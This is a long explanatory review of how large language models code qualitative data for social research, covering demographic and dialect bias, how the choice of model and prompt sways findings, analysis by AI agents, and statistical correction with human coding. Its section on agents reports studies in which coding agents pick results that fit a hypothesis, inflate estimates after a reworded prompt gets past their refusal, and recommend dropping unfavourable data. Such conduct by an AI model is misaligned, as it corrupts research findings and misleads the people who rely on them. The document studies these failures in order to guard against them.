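The closest recent test suggests that newer models are much better at this kind of coding, but that their errors still cluster in sensitive topics. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 imaginary statements by refugees about what they needed in a camp. Two experienced coders had each chosen the main need in every statement, and a lead researcher had settled their disagreements.

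The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. In April 2026, 32 of the 46 configurations reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable coding. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, close to the 0.938 between the two human coders.

The team then examined 14 of the reliable models more closely. Thirteen made a disproportionate number of errors on physical safety and 11 on income, but only three on medical treatment. Marston and colleagues point out that people usually state a need for food or medicine directly but may only hint at violence, because naming it could put them at risk.

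Models also differed in how well they recognised discrimination. When a speaker described a clinic turning them away because of who they were, some models coded the need as medical treatment. Six of the 14 models got fewer than 80% of such statements right, and another six got more than 91%. There were only 19 such statements, so two or three answers separate the two sets of models.

Such errors can distort comparisons between groups even if the model treats every speaker alike. Suppose that 30% of a minority and 5% of the majority in a camp name discrimination as their main need, and that a model miscodes 40% of these statements, from both groups, as a need for medical care. The coded data will show discrimination as the main need of 18% of the minority and 3% of the majority, which cuts a 25-point gap to 15. The errors will also add 12 points to the minority's apparent need for medical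 care and only 2 points to the majority's. The camp might then build a clinic but leave the discrimination in place, so that the same people are still turned away.

This matters to teams that choose a local model for privacy. The six models that were weak on discrimination included gpt-oss-120b, which otherwise performed as well as several commercial models, and gpt-oss-20b, the small model behind the ChatQDA interview tool. Gemma 4 31B, another model that anyone can download, did well on discrimination, so a team does not have to choose between privacy and protection against discrimination.

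The study probably overstates how well the models perform. All the statements were in English, a Claude model wrote them from the researchers' outlines, and real interviews are messier. The study's lead organisation, KoboToolbox, provides a data collection platform with built-in AI coding, though it reported every model's results, including the poor ones. Because the speakers were imaginary, the study could not test whether errors differed between real groups of people.

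### Names and dialect

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested whether signs of a person's race change how models code a text. The study collected more than four million yes-or-no judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Törnberg changed only the first names in 211 short biographies. The models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined than people with White names, by 6 percentage points on average. They rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, by about 4 points, but also as less confident and less sociable. Most of the gaps were small. After correction for the large number of tests, only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant, though a gap often had the same direction in nearly every model.

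Hiring was an exception, as all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid this well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected. A researcher who tested a model only on hiring and names could wrongly conclude that it had no prejudice against minorities.

The other experiment compared 35 short texts in standard American English with versions of the same texts in African American English. The gaps were far larger.

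| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers for African American English (percentage points) | Models showing the gap, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 |

The figures for anger are the most relevant to research interviews. A study could report a 15-point difference in anger between two equally angry groups if everyone in the first spoke African American English and everyone in the second spoke standard English. If only 30% of the first group spoke African American English, the false difference would be about 4.6 points, which would easily be statistically significant in a study with thousands of participants.

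The gap in professional tone is harder to interpret. Many people would take "professional tone" to mean standard English, so a human coder might give the same answer, and Törnberg had no expert codes to compare with. Törnberg replies that African American English follows its own consistent rules and that nothing in linguistics justifies marking it down. That is right about the dialect, but it doesn't settle what a particular research team means by "professional", so the team should define the code before anyone applies it. The anger and toxicity results avoid this difficulty because the paired texts had the same content.

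Törnberg also built the African American English texts by systematically applying a list of grammatical features. The texts may therefore contain more of these features than ordinary speech does, and the real gaps could be smaller than the measured ones.

De-identification would protect participants from part of this bias as a side effect. Masking names before coding removes the cue that Törnberg varied in the first experiment, but it leaves dialect in the text, which had much larger effects.

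Models may also change what speakers of African American English said. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six downloadable models and found that they favoured standard English when continuing a text written in African American English. The effect was strongest for grammar such as "ain't nobody". The study did not test coding, but a model that extracts quotations from interviews could plausibly "correct" them in the same way, so that readers would see wording the participants never used.

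Refusals may also cause errors that differ between groups. The Gemini models in Törnberg's dialect experiment returned only 75–80% of the requested judgements because they declined some tasks about negative qualities. Törnberg left the missing answers out of the analysis. If a model refuses more often to analyse interviews from one group, perhaps because those interviews describe more violence, the team loses more of that group's data.

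### Gender in care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) found a gender gap in one model and none in another. Rickman took real care notes about 617 older people in London and created a second version of each that differed only in the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Any consistent difference between the summaries of the two versions had to come from the model.

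Google's Gemma wrote about men's health more often and more directly. Across all its summaries, it used words for physical health about 5% more often for men, and words for mental health about 8% more often. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. In one pair of summaries based on the same record, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had "subsequent health complications".

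Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. All the models together invented only 18 diagnoses in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma was mainly omitting women's conditions.

Rickman is mainly concerned that social workers who read such summaries may give women less care than they need. The omissions would also distort research. If a team summarises long records with a model and then counts conditions in the summaries, it will miss a chest infection that the model summarised as "health complications". The error $e$ is then negative for women more often than for men, and the team will conclude that men are sicker.

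Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. This is good evidence that such bias is avoidable, although Rickman also used Llama 3 to create the gender-swapped notes, which might have favoured it slightly. Both models were small versions released in 2024, and the notes were no longer than 500 words, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would handle decades of records.

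The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias detected it. That proportion probably overstates the problem, because researchers are more likely to test where they expect bias, and journals may prefer to publish studies that find it. Several of the studies used models that predate ChatGPT.

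### Languages other than English

Models can perform well in many languages, at least on simple tasks. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites a study in which GPT models were effective at analysing psychological content in 12 languages. But the review also points out that researchers turn to models because good human coding is hard to get in many languages, and that the same shortage leaves them little to check the models against.

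Complicated coding schemes are harder for models. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, gave eight models sentences from election manifestos in 32 languages and asked them to choose among 56 codes that political scientists have used for years. The stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the right code for 31–48% of sentences and the right broad area, such as the economy or welfare, for 53–65%. Even when Li and Fang gave four cheaper models the correct area and only the codes within it, those models chose the wrong code for about half the sentences.

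A small model that the Manifesto Project had trained on expert codes reached 52% on a separate set of sentences. This agrees with the Rohingya study, though the different test sentences mean that scores for the two kinds of model are not directly comparable. Li and Fang also included more sentences with rare codes than manifestos normally contain, and mostly ran the models with little or no reasoning, so the low scores do not mean that models are wrong half the time on ordinary coding. They do suggest that comparing parties across countries is risky when the comparison depends on fine distinctions in a specialised scheme.

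Models can struggle with some kinds of answer even in a widely used language. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo code German survey respondents' reasons for taking part, and warned that models handle vague or empty answers poorly, which could change the overall results. People with little time or interest give more such answers, so the errors may affect them more. Similarly, none of the newer models in the refugee-camp test was consistently good at recognising needs outside the listed categories.

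### Studies that found little bias

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models' labels on four tasks with those of people of different genders, races and levels of education. It found no clear tendency for the models to side with any group. Even where a difference was statistically significant, the probability of agreeing with a group was between 0.46 and 0.55.

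This result is compatible with Törnberg's because the two studies measured different things. One measured whose opinions the labels match, and the other whether the labels change with the identity of the person in the text. If Black and White annotators mostly agree about a set of posts, a model can match both groups equally well and still overestimate the anger in posts written in African American English.

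*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 online workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the disagreements were concentrated in texts that also divided the students. This suggests that many of a model's apparent errors are reasonable readings of ambiguous passages.

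This weakens the case against models in general, but a model could still make more errors about one group if ambiguous passages are more common in that group. Hints of violence are harder to code than requests for rice, so a model that tends to resolve doubtful cases in the same direction will be wrong more often about refugees who hint at violence.

The human codes can be wrong too. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) reviewed a model's apparent mistakes. People departing from their own written definitions accounted for 96% of the codes the model seemed to have assigned wrongly in one dataset and 66% in another. Li and Fang found 590 cases of a sentence being repeated within a manifesto. In 161 of them, trained coders had not given the sentence the same code each time, although the surrounding text may sometimes have justified this.

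Inconsistency of this kind makes a model look less accurate than it is, but it need not create a false difference between groups. An earlier study by Törnberg, cited in the multilingual review, found that GPT-4 was more accurate than human classifiers at its task and no more biased. Prejudice among human coders is a more serious problem than inconsistency, because the model may share it. If coders who rarely hear African American English also mistake it for anger, their codes will agree with the model's, and comparing the two will not reveal the bias. It would therefore be worth including in the blood-pressure study at least some coders who grew up with the dialects that the patients speak.

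## How the choice of model and prompt changes a finding

The errors that distorted the analysis of the Rohingya interviews came from particular models with particular prompts. With another model or a reworded prompt, the errors would have been different, and the finding might have been too. An analysis's configuration is the model, prompt and settings that the researcher uses for it.

### Choices that come before any coding

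Suppose the blood-pressure team wants to know whether women blame side effects more often than men do. The team faces at least seven choices before the model codes any passages, and any choice it ignores is left to a default.

| Choice | Options | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Commercial or local, large or small | The account's current model does the work, and the provider may replace it mid-study |
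| Definition of the code | A phrase, or half a page with borderline cases | The model applies whatever "blame" usually means in its training text |
| Worked examples | None, or several coded passages | None |
| Text per request | A sentence, an answer or a whole interview | Whatever the researcher happens to paste in |
| Reasoning | Label at once, or reason first | Depends on the model |
| Randomness setting | Zero or higher | The provider's default, which usually lets answers vary |
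| Unclear or refused answers | Count as "no", drop, or ask again | Whoever wrote the script has decided, and that may be an agent |

Three models, four definitions, two amounts of text and two ways of treating unclear answers make 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations, and researchers could defend any of them in a methods section. Human coders would need years to work through 48 versions of a codebook, but a model might do it in a day.

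A model can give different results from run to run even with its randomness set to zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which the computing systems that run the model caused accuracy to vary between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

### How this differs from p-hacking

P-hacking means trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result. A researcher might drop some outliers, add a control variable or look only at people over 50. The usual threshold, p < 0.05, lets chance produce a false finding 5% of the time, but only for a single test. If a researcher runs ten independent tests where no real difference exists, the chance that at least one is significant is

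$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Changing the model or prompt changes the data, unlike p-hacking, which means running different analyses on the same data. Each combination of model and prompt produces a new column of codes, and the researcher runs the same regression on that column. A researcher could write down the regression in advance, never change it, and still get a different answer with each combination.

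In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients, 30% of each group truly blame side effects. Three configurations of model and prompt each find 90% of those patients and differ only in which other patients they wrongly flag.

| Configuration | Others wrongly flagged, group A | Others wrongly flagged, group B | Estimated rates, A and B | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 34% and 41% | B complains more |
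| 2 | 15% | 15% | 37.5% and 37.5% | No difference |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 41% and 34% | A complains more |

All three code 86.5% of patients correctly, so a check of overall accuracy against expert codes could not tell them apart.

Picking the configuration with the largest effect also exaggerates that effect. Messing gives a formula for the size of the exaggeration when someone tries $K$ configurations whose estimates vary around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$:

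$$\text{expected exaggeration} = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \times \sigma$$

Each $Z$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. For ten configurations, the first factor is about 1.54. If the estimated gap between men and women has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across configurations, the largest of ten estimates will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Messing gives an example of such selection from outside social science. Before the launch of Llama 4, 27 private variants competed on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and only the top scorer's result was made public.

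A researcher can choose a model or prompt that leads to a wrong conclusion without being dishonest. Researchers normally reword a prompt until the codes look right, and the codes may look right partly because they fit what the researchers expected. LLM hacking means reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of the configuration, whether on purpose or by accident.

### How often the conclusion is wrong

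Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Large Language Model Hacking* and measured how often such hacking happens. They reviewed 93 papers for usable data and chose 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies. The tasks included judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, whether a tweet presents content moderation as a problem, and whether a post is polite. The usual safeguard in the literature was to try several models on a small hand-coded sample and use the best one for the rest. In their tests, this lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

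They ran 18 versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o on the tasks, with five to seven prompts each, and collected 13 million labels. They then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets that do and do not contain the word "Trump". For every hypothesis they ran the same regression twice, once on the human labels and once on the model's labels, and compared the conclusions.

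A model's codes could lead to a wrong conclusion in three ways. They could show a significant difference where the human codes showed none (a Type I error), miss a difference that the human codes showed (Type II), or show a significant difference in the opposite direction (Type S). The team defined the risk of LLM hacking as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{Type I rate} + \text{Type II rate} + \text{Type S rate}}{2}$$

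The first rate covers only hypotheses where the human codes show no difference, and the other two cover only hypotheses where the human codes show one. The formula therefore averages the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis.

| Source of the codes | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
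| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels picked at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model, and more of them usually make it more capable.

The strongest models give wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, a figure that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference. GPT-4o was wrong for 36% of the hypotheses with a difference and 26% of those without one. In a field that mostly tests for differences that don't exist, its error rate would be closer to 26%.

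Larger models missed fewer differences, but the largest Llama model produced false ones as often as the smallest. Random labels produced far fewer false differences than any model did, as expected, because random errors mostly hide differences.

Even when a model's codes led to the right conclusion, the size of the effect was usually wrong. Among the significant effects that GPT-4o got in the right direction, only 2.7% were within 10% of the size found with human codes.

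### How easily someone could choose the conclusion

Risk applies to a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration and reports the result. Baumann and colleagues also measured feasibility, the share of hypotheses for which at least one of the configurations they tried gives the wrong conclusion. Feasibility applies to a researcher who tries all the configurations and reports whichever result suits them.

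| Wrong conclusion | All 18 models | The seven strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a difference where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| Hide a real difference | 98.1% | 68.1% |

With all 18 models to choose from, a researcher could reverse the direction of a real difference in 68.3% of cases. The researcher could also reach the correct conclusion in more than 96% of cases.

Some of the 18 models are so small that a reviewer might object to them, so the column for the seven strongest models is a better guide to what could get past a journal. The figures in both columns also depend on how many configurations the team tried, and a more determined person could try more.

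The figures for the strongest models also suggest that different configurations make the same mistakes. Those seven models reported a false difference about 27% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, eight configurations would find a false difference for 92% of hypotheses, because $1 - 0.73^8 \approx 0.92$. The team had at least 35 configurations of these models for each task, yet found a false difference for only 69.7% of hypotheses. The errors therefore seem to cluster, with many configurations wrong about some hypotheses and none wrong about others. Agreement among five configurations is reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies.

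### What predicts a wrong conclusion

The risk was highest when the result was close to the significance threshold. When the human codes gave a p-value near 0.05, the model's codes produced a false difference about 70% of the time. The risk was still substantial for results further from the threshold.

High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task with 489 essays, some configurations scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy (the weighted F1 score) and still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. Agreement among the human coders did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion, so a code that people find easy to apply is not necessarily safe to automate.

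Prompt design accounted for under 1% of the variation in risk that the team's statistical model could explain. That figure covers only two general features of a prompt, whether it included worked examples and how detailed it was. It doesn't measure the effect of changing particular words, and the study found that minor rewording could change a model's labels drastically. The statistical model also explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. These results suggest that no style of prompt makes a conclusion safe, and that nobody can tell in advance which wording will mislead.

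### Doubts about these figures

Baumann and colleagues treated the human codes as the truth. To make this assumption more reasonable, they dropped texts on which the coders disagreed, which probably made the remaining texts easier than those in a real study. But they could not do this in 14 of the 37 tasks, where each text had only one human label. Some of the model's conclusions that they counted as wrong may therefore be right. The comparison of 13 models with doctoral students and online workers, described earlier, found that models and people mostly disagreed about texts that also divided the people.

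The study also reduces each conclusion to whether a result is significant. If the human codes give p = 0.04 and the model's codes give p = 0.06, this counts as an error even if the two estimates are almost identical. A second team of human coders would also have changed some conclusions in this way, but the risk table compares the models only with random baselines, not with a second human team. The authors accept that two results can differ in significance without differing significantly from each other. They found that the risk was largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

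About half of the hypotheses split texts by a keyword instead of by information from the original study, such as the author's gender. The keyword hypotheses are useful for testing a method, but few researchers would put most of them in a paper.

The most serious doubt is whether the results apply to current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the team limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left no room for the reasoning that current models do before they answer. Stronger models in the study had lower risk, so a current model's risk would probably be below 31%. It is hard to say how much lower, because the gains shrank as models grew. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut Llama's risk from 50% to 37%, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it only to 32%.

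Messing's tests use newer models but do not repeat the experiment. In one test, three models rated whether 141 answers from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were safe. The choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and the wording of the prompt by itself for less than 0.5%. Another 12% came from rating models reacting differently to the same change in wording. The rating models disagreed mainly about borderline answers, which were about 6% of the total.

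Usual standard errors ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model and prompt. In Messing's safety test and a second test on political texts, they were 53–70% too small, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large. If the same were true of the false finding in the patient example, its $z$ of 3.2 would fall to between 1.0 and 1.5, and the team would report no clear difference. Collecting more texts does not help, because it narrows the interval around one configuration's answer. When Messing compared models' ratings with a reference based on all the configurations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the reference value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons.

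A careless prompt can matter more than these averages suggest. In a multiple-choice test that Messing also ran, one of the five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to prompts from under 3% to 70%.

Messing wrote the paper with funding from MLCommons, which publishes the safety benchmark in question, and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. Neither connection gives Messing an obvious reason to find that benchmark results are less certain than they look.

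### Agents that run the whole analysis

An agent also makes choices after coding the data, such as how to measure each variable. Human researchers disagree about such choices too. In one experiment, 29 teams analysed the same data on football referees. Twenty found significant evidence that referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin, and nine did not. Such experiments used to be rare because they need dozens of teams, but agents have made them easy to run.

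Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for one investment fund and asked them six questions about how the market had changed. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the change in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of this spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares, and agents that made the same choice differed by at most a quarter of a point. A choice about how to compute market efficiency changed the sign of the typical estimate.

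Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the reports, which left the disagreement almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, most of the disagreement disappeared, largely because the agents copied those reports. A research group that has several agents check each other's work could therefore get agreement that is only weak evidence that the analysis is right.

Agents do much better when someone has already made the analytical choices. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of 48 published social science papers. The best three agents' estimates had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time.

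### Pushing an agent towards a result

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents analyse three datasets, including the one on referees, in 4,946 separate runs. They varied the model and the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was plausible, telling others that it was implausible, and encouraging others to search for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions. Most of this difference came from asking agents to search for supporting results, while telling them that the hypothesis was plausible had only a modest effect.

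A second model checked every run for serious faults, such as invented results, and rejected a third of them. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most encouraging instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent a belief could be enough to change its findings. They gave agents a short paragraph stating a view, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. Agents given opposite views on immigration reached different estimates from the same survey, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between the estimates of human researchers with opposite views. A smaller gap remained when the team shuffled the data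 to remove any relationship between immigration and attitudes.

The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which analysis to report. Agents with the pro-immigration view were more likely to measure immigration by new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones.

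A reviewing model from another company found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and at least two of three human expert reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. These approvals are weaker evidence of sound analysis than they seem, because the experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. But the reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper contains, so journal readers would probably not have noticed a problem either. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

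Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran a similar test on the same immigration question and got a different answer. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each with three sets of instructions and counted the runs that concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
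| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Told to hold an anti-immigration view | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told to select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Here a belief made no detectable difference. The results probably differ partly because the teams measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, while Miao's team looked at the single analysis each agent chose to report after ten rounds in which it could react to earlier results. The teams also used different models. Researchers who tell an agent what they expect to find should assume that this may affect the result, especially if the agent can try many analyses and pick one.

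The request to select supporting results changed Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates, so a reader who checked only the regression tables would have found nothing odd. With neutral instructions, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the request, it did so in only eight of 20. In at least ten of the 12 runs without such a rule, it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

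Rewording a prompt can lead a coding agent to carry out an analysis it would otherwise refuse. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, summarise an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed four published datasets that showed little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct. When the researchers described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents tried many versions of the analysis and inflated the estimates. The inflation was larger where the study design left more choices open.

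*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run experiments comparing two versions of a product. In some sessions it recommended removing the days with unfavourable results. One user had asked whether there were valid reasons to remove a date, which sounds like a reasonable question.

### When the write-up overstates the result

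Even when the numbers are fixed, the tone of a prompt can change how a model interprets them. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of four invented studies and asked it to interpret them, using requests in four different tones and repeating each combination 30 times. The model almost never misread the results when the request was neutral. When told to be brutally critical, it wrongly cast doubt on a real effect in 97% of responses. When told to look hard for anything meaningful, in all 30 responses it misjudged a study that was too small to show anything.

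Most of those 30 responses said too confidently that there was no effect, when the correct conclusion was that nobody could tell. Another model scored the responses and may have judged some more strictly than a person would. Still, the first result is a warning for researchers who ask a model to attack their findings as a precaution, because harsh criticism from a model told to be harsh is weak evidence of a flaw.

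Agents can also misjudge their own work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents completed all the engineering for two unpublished research questions without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. One reason was the agents' poor judgement about what makes research publishable. Running an analysis correctly and judging what it is worth seem to be separate skills, and agents are currently much better at the first.

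### Reporting the whole range of results

When many configurations of model and prompt are reasonable, a team can run a wide selection of them and report every result, which is called a multiverse analysis. Readers can then see whether, for example, women blame side effects more often in 46 of 48 configurations or in only 20.

Gao and Xiao applied the idea to ten papers from a management journal. One agent listed the choices that each paper's authors could have made, and another removed the invalid options before anyone saw a result. A third ran all the remaining analyses, and a fourth checked the work. The agents reproduced every paper's original estimates. The main finding kept its direction and stayed significant in none of the valid analyses for two papers, and in at most 78% of them for the others. A low share does not show that a finding is false, because the agents decided which analyses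 were valid, and in three papers they rejected the authors' own main choice. But the papers mostly did not mention the choices that could overturn their findings.

Miao and colleagues propose a single number for the same purpose, the m-value. A p-value describes how unusual a result would be if chance alone were at work and the analysis were fixed. The m-value describes how unusual the result is among all the analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data:

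$$m = 2 \times \min(\text{share of analyses with a result as low or lower},\ \text{share with a result as high or higher})$$

A published result has an m-value of 0.02 if only 1% of reasonable analyses give an effect as large. The team had agents produce 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question, for about $100, and compared the human researchers' results with them. If the human results were typical of these analyses, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results.

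Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. But some researchers may have chosen unusual analyses because they knew the subject better than the agents did. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had not tried. The m-value therefore depends on how good the agents' list of reasonable analyses is. A small m-value is a reason to question a result, but not to reject it.

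Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, is the standard protection against p-hacking, but it works less well when a language model analyses the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that someone who reruns the published configuration may get the same result even if the researcher chose the configuration to produce it. A researcher can also try 48 configurations in private, preregister the best one and then run the study as if for the first time. This would be far too expensive with human coders.

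The paper proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. Researchers cannot try out prompts on such a model, so they cannot know which one will give the result they want. They have to wait for the release, but new models now arrive every few months. However, successive models from the same company may make similar mistakes, so a prompt that produces a false difference with one model could well do so with the next. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering several configurations and reporting all of them. This makes it harder to choose a convenient result, but a team still needs some human codes to correct errors that the configurations share.

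## Correcting results with human coding

A validation sample is a randomly chosen part of the data that people code by hand to measure and correct a model's errors. Many teams already hand-code a few hundred passages to report the model's accuracy, and with a little more arithmetic they can use the same codes to correct their findings.

### Drawing the sample

The sample has to be random because the team assumes that the model makes the same kinds of errors, equally often, in the hand-coded cases and the rest. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients, 30% of each group truly blame side effects, but the model reports 34% for group A and 41% for group B. A research assistant who checks only the patients the model flagged will find 70 wrong flags in group A and 140 in group B. Removing them lowers both estimates to 27%, which is too low because nobody has looked for the 30 patients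 in each group whose complaints the model missed. If the model had missed more patients in one group than in the other, the comparison would be wrong too.

If some patients refuse AI analysis and the team codes their interviews by hand, those interviews can't also serve as the validation sample, because these patients probably differ from those who agreed. Pilot interviews from another clinic have the same problem.

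The team also has to measure errors within each group it compares. The model overstates the rate by 4 points in group A and 11 in group B, or 7.5 on average. Subtracting 7.5 from both estimates gives 26.5% and 33.5%, so the false 7-point gap remains.

Overall accuracy does not help either, because it does not show whether the errors differ between the groups. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 95% confidence intervals based on codes that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

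Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, suggest also using the validation sample to choose the model and prompt with the smallest bias. This is risky if the same cases then supply the correction. A team that rewords its prompt until the model agrees with 400 hand-coded patients will see fewer errors among them than among everyone else, and will correct too little. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the correction is valid only if the model's codes do not depend on the data used for the inference. The simplest solution is to hand-code extra patients for developing the prompt and leave them out of the validation sample.

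### The correction

Survey statisticians have long used the method under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted it to machine-learning models. Their estimate of an average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the model's code and $y$ is the human code. The first term averages the model's codes over the $N$ cases that only the model has coded. The second averages the difference between the human code and the model's code over the $n$ cases in the validation sample.

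Suppose the blood-pressure team draws 200 further people at random from each group, and both the model and trained coders code them. In group A, the human codes will be about 4 points lower than the model's on average, so the corrected estimate is 34 − 4 = 30%. In group B, they will be about 11 points lower, which gives 41 − 11 = 30%. Any single study's estimates will still differ from 30% by chance, but they will no longer be systematically too high.

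The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two terms:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

In group B, the differences between human and model codes have a variance of about 0.158, and the model's codes have a variance of about 0.242. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore $\sqrt{0.158/200 + 0.242/1000} \approx 0.032$, or 3.2 points. With the 200 human codes alone it would be $\sqrt{0.21/200}$, which is also about 3.2 points, so the model's codes for 1,000 people add almost no precision. In group A, where the model makes fewer mistakes, adding its codes reduces the standard error from 3.2 points to about 2.7.

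The formula wastes information when the model is poor, because it gives the model's codes full weight. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, $\lambda$, chosen to make the result as precise as possible. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes this version as

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \lambda f_j)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the average of the human codes. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight. In the example, the best weights are about 0.62 for group A and 0.51 for group B.

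| | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the model's codes alone | 34% | 41% | 7 points |
| Corrected estimate, on average | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Standard error, 200 human codes alone | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Standard error, corrected at full weight | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Standard error, corrected at the best weight | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Having the model code 2,000 people improves the comparison about as much as hand-coding 40 more people in each group if the model's codes get full weight, and about 150 more if they get the best weight. The gain depends on how closely the model's codes follow the human ones. If the two were unrelated, the best weight would be zero and the model's codes would add nothing.

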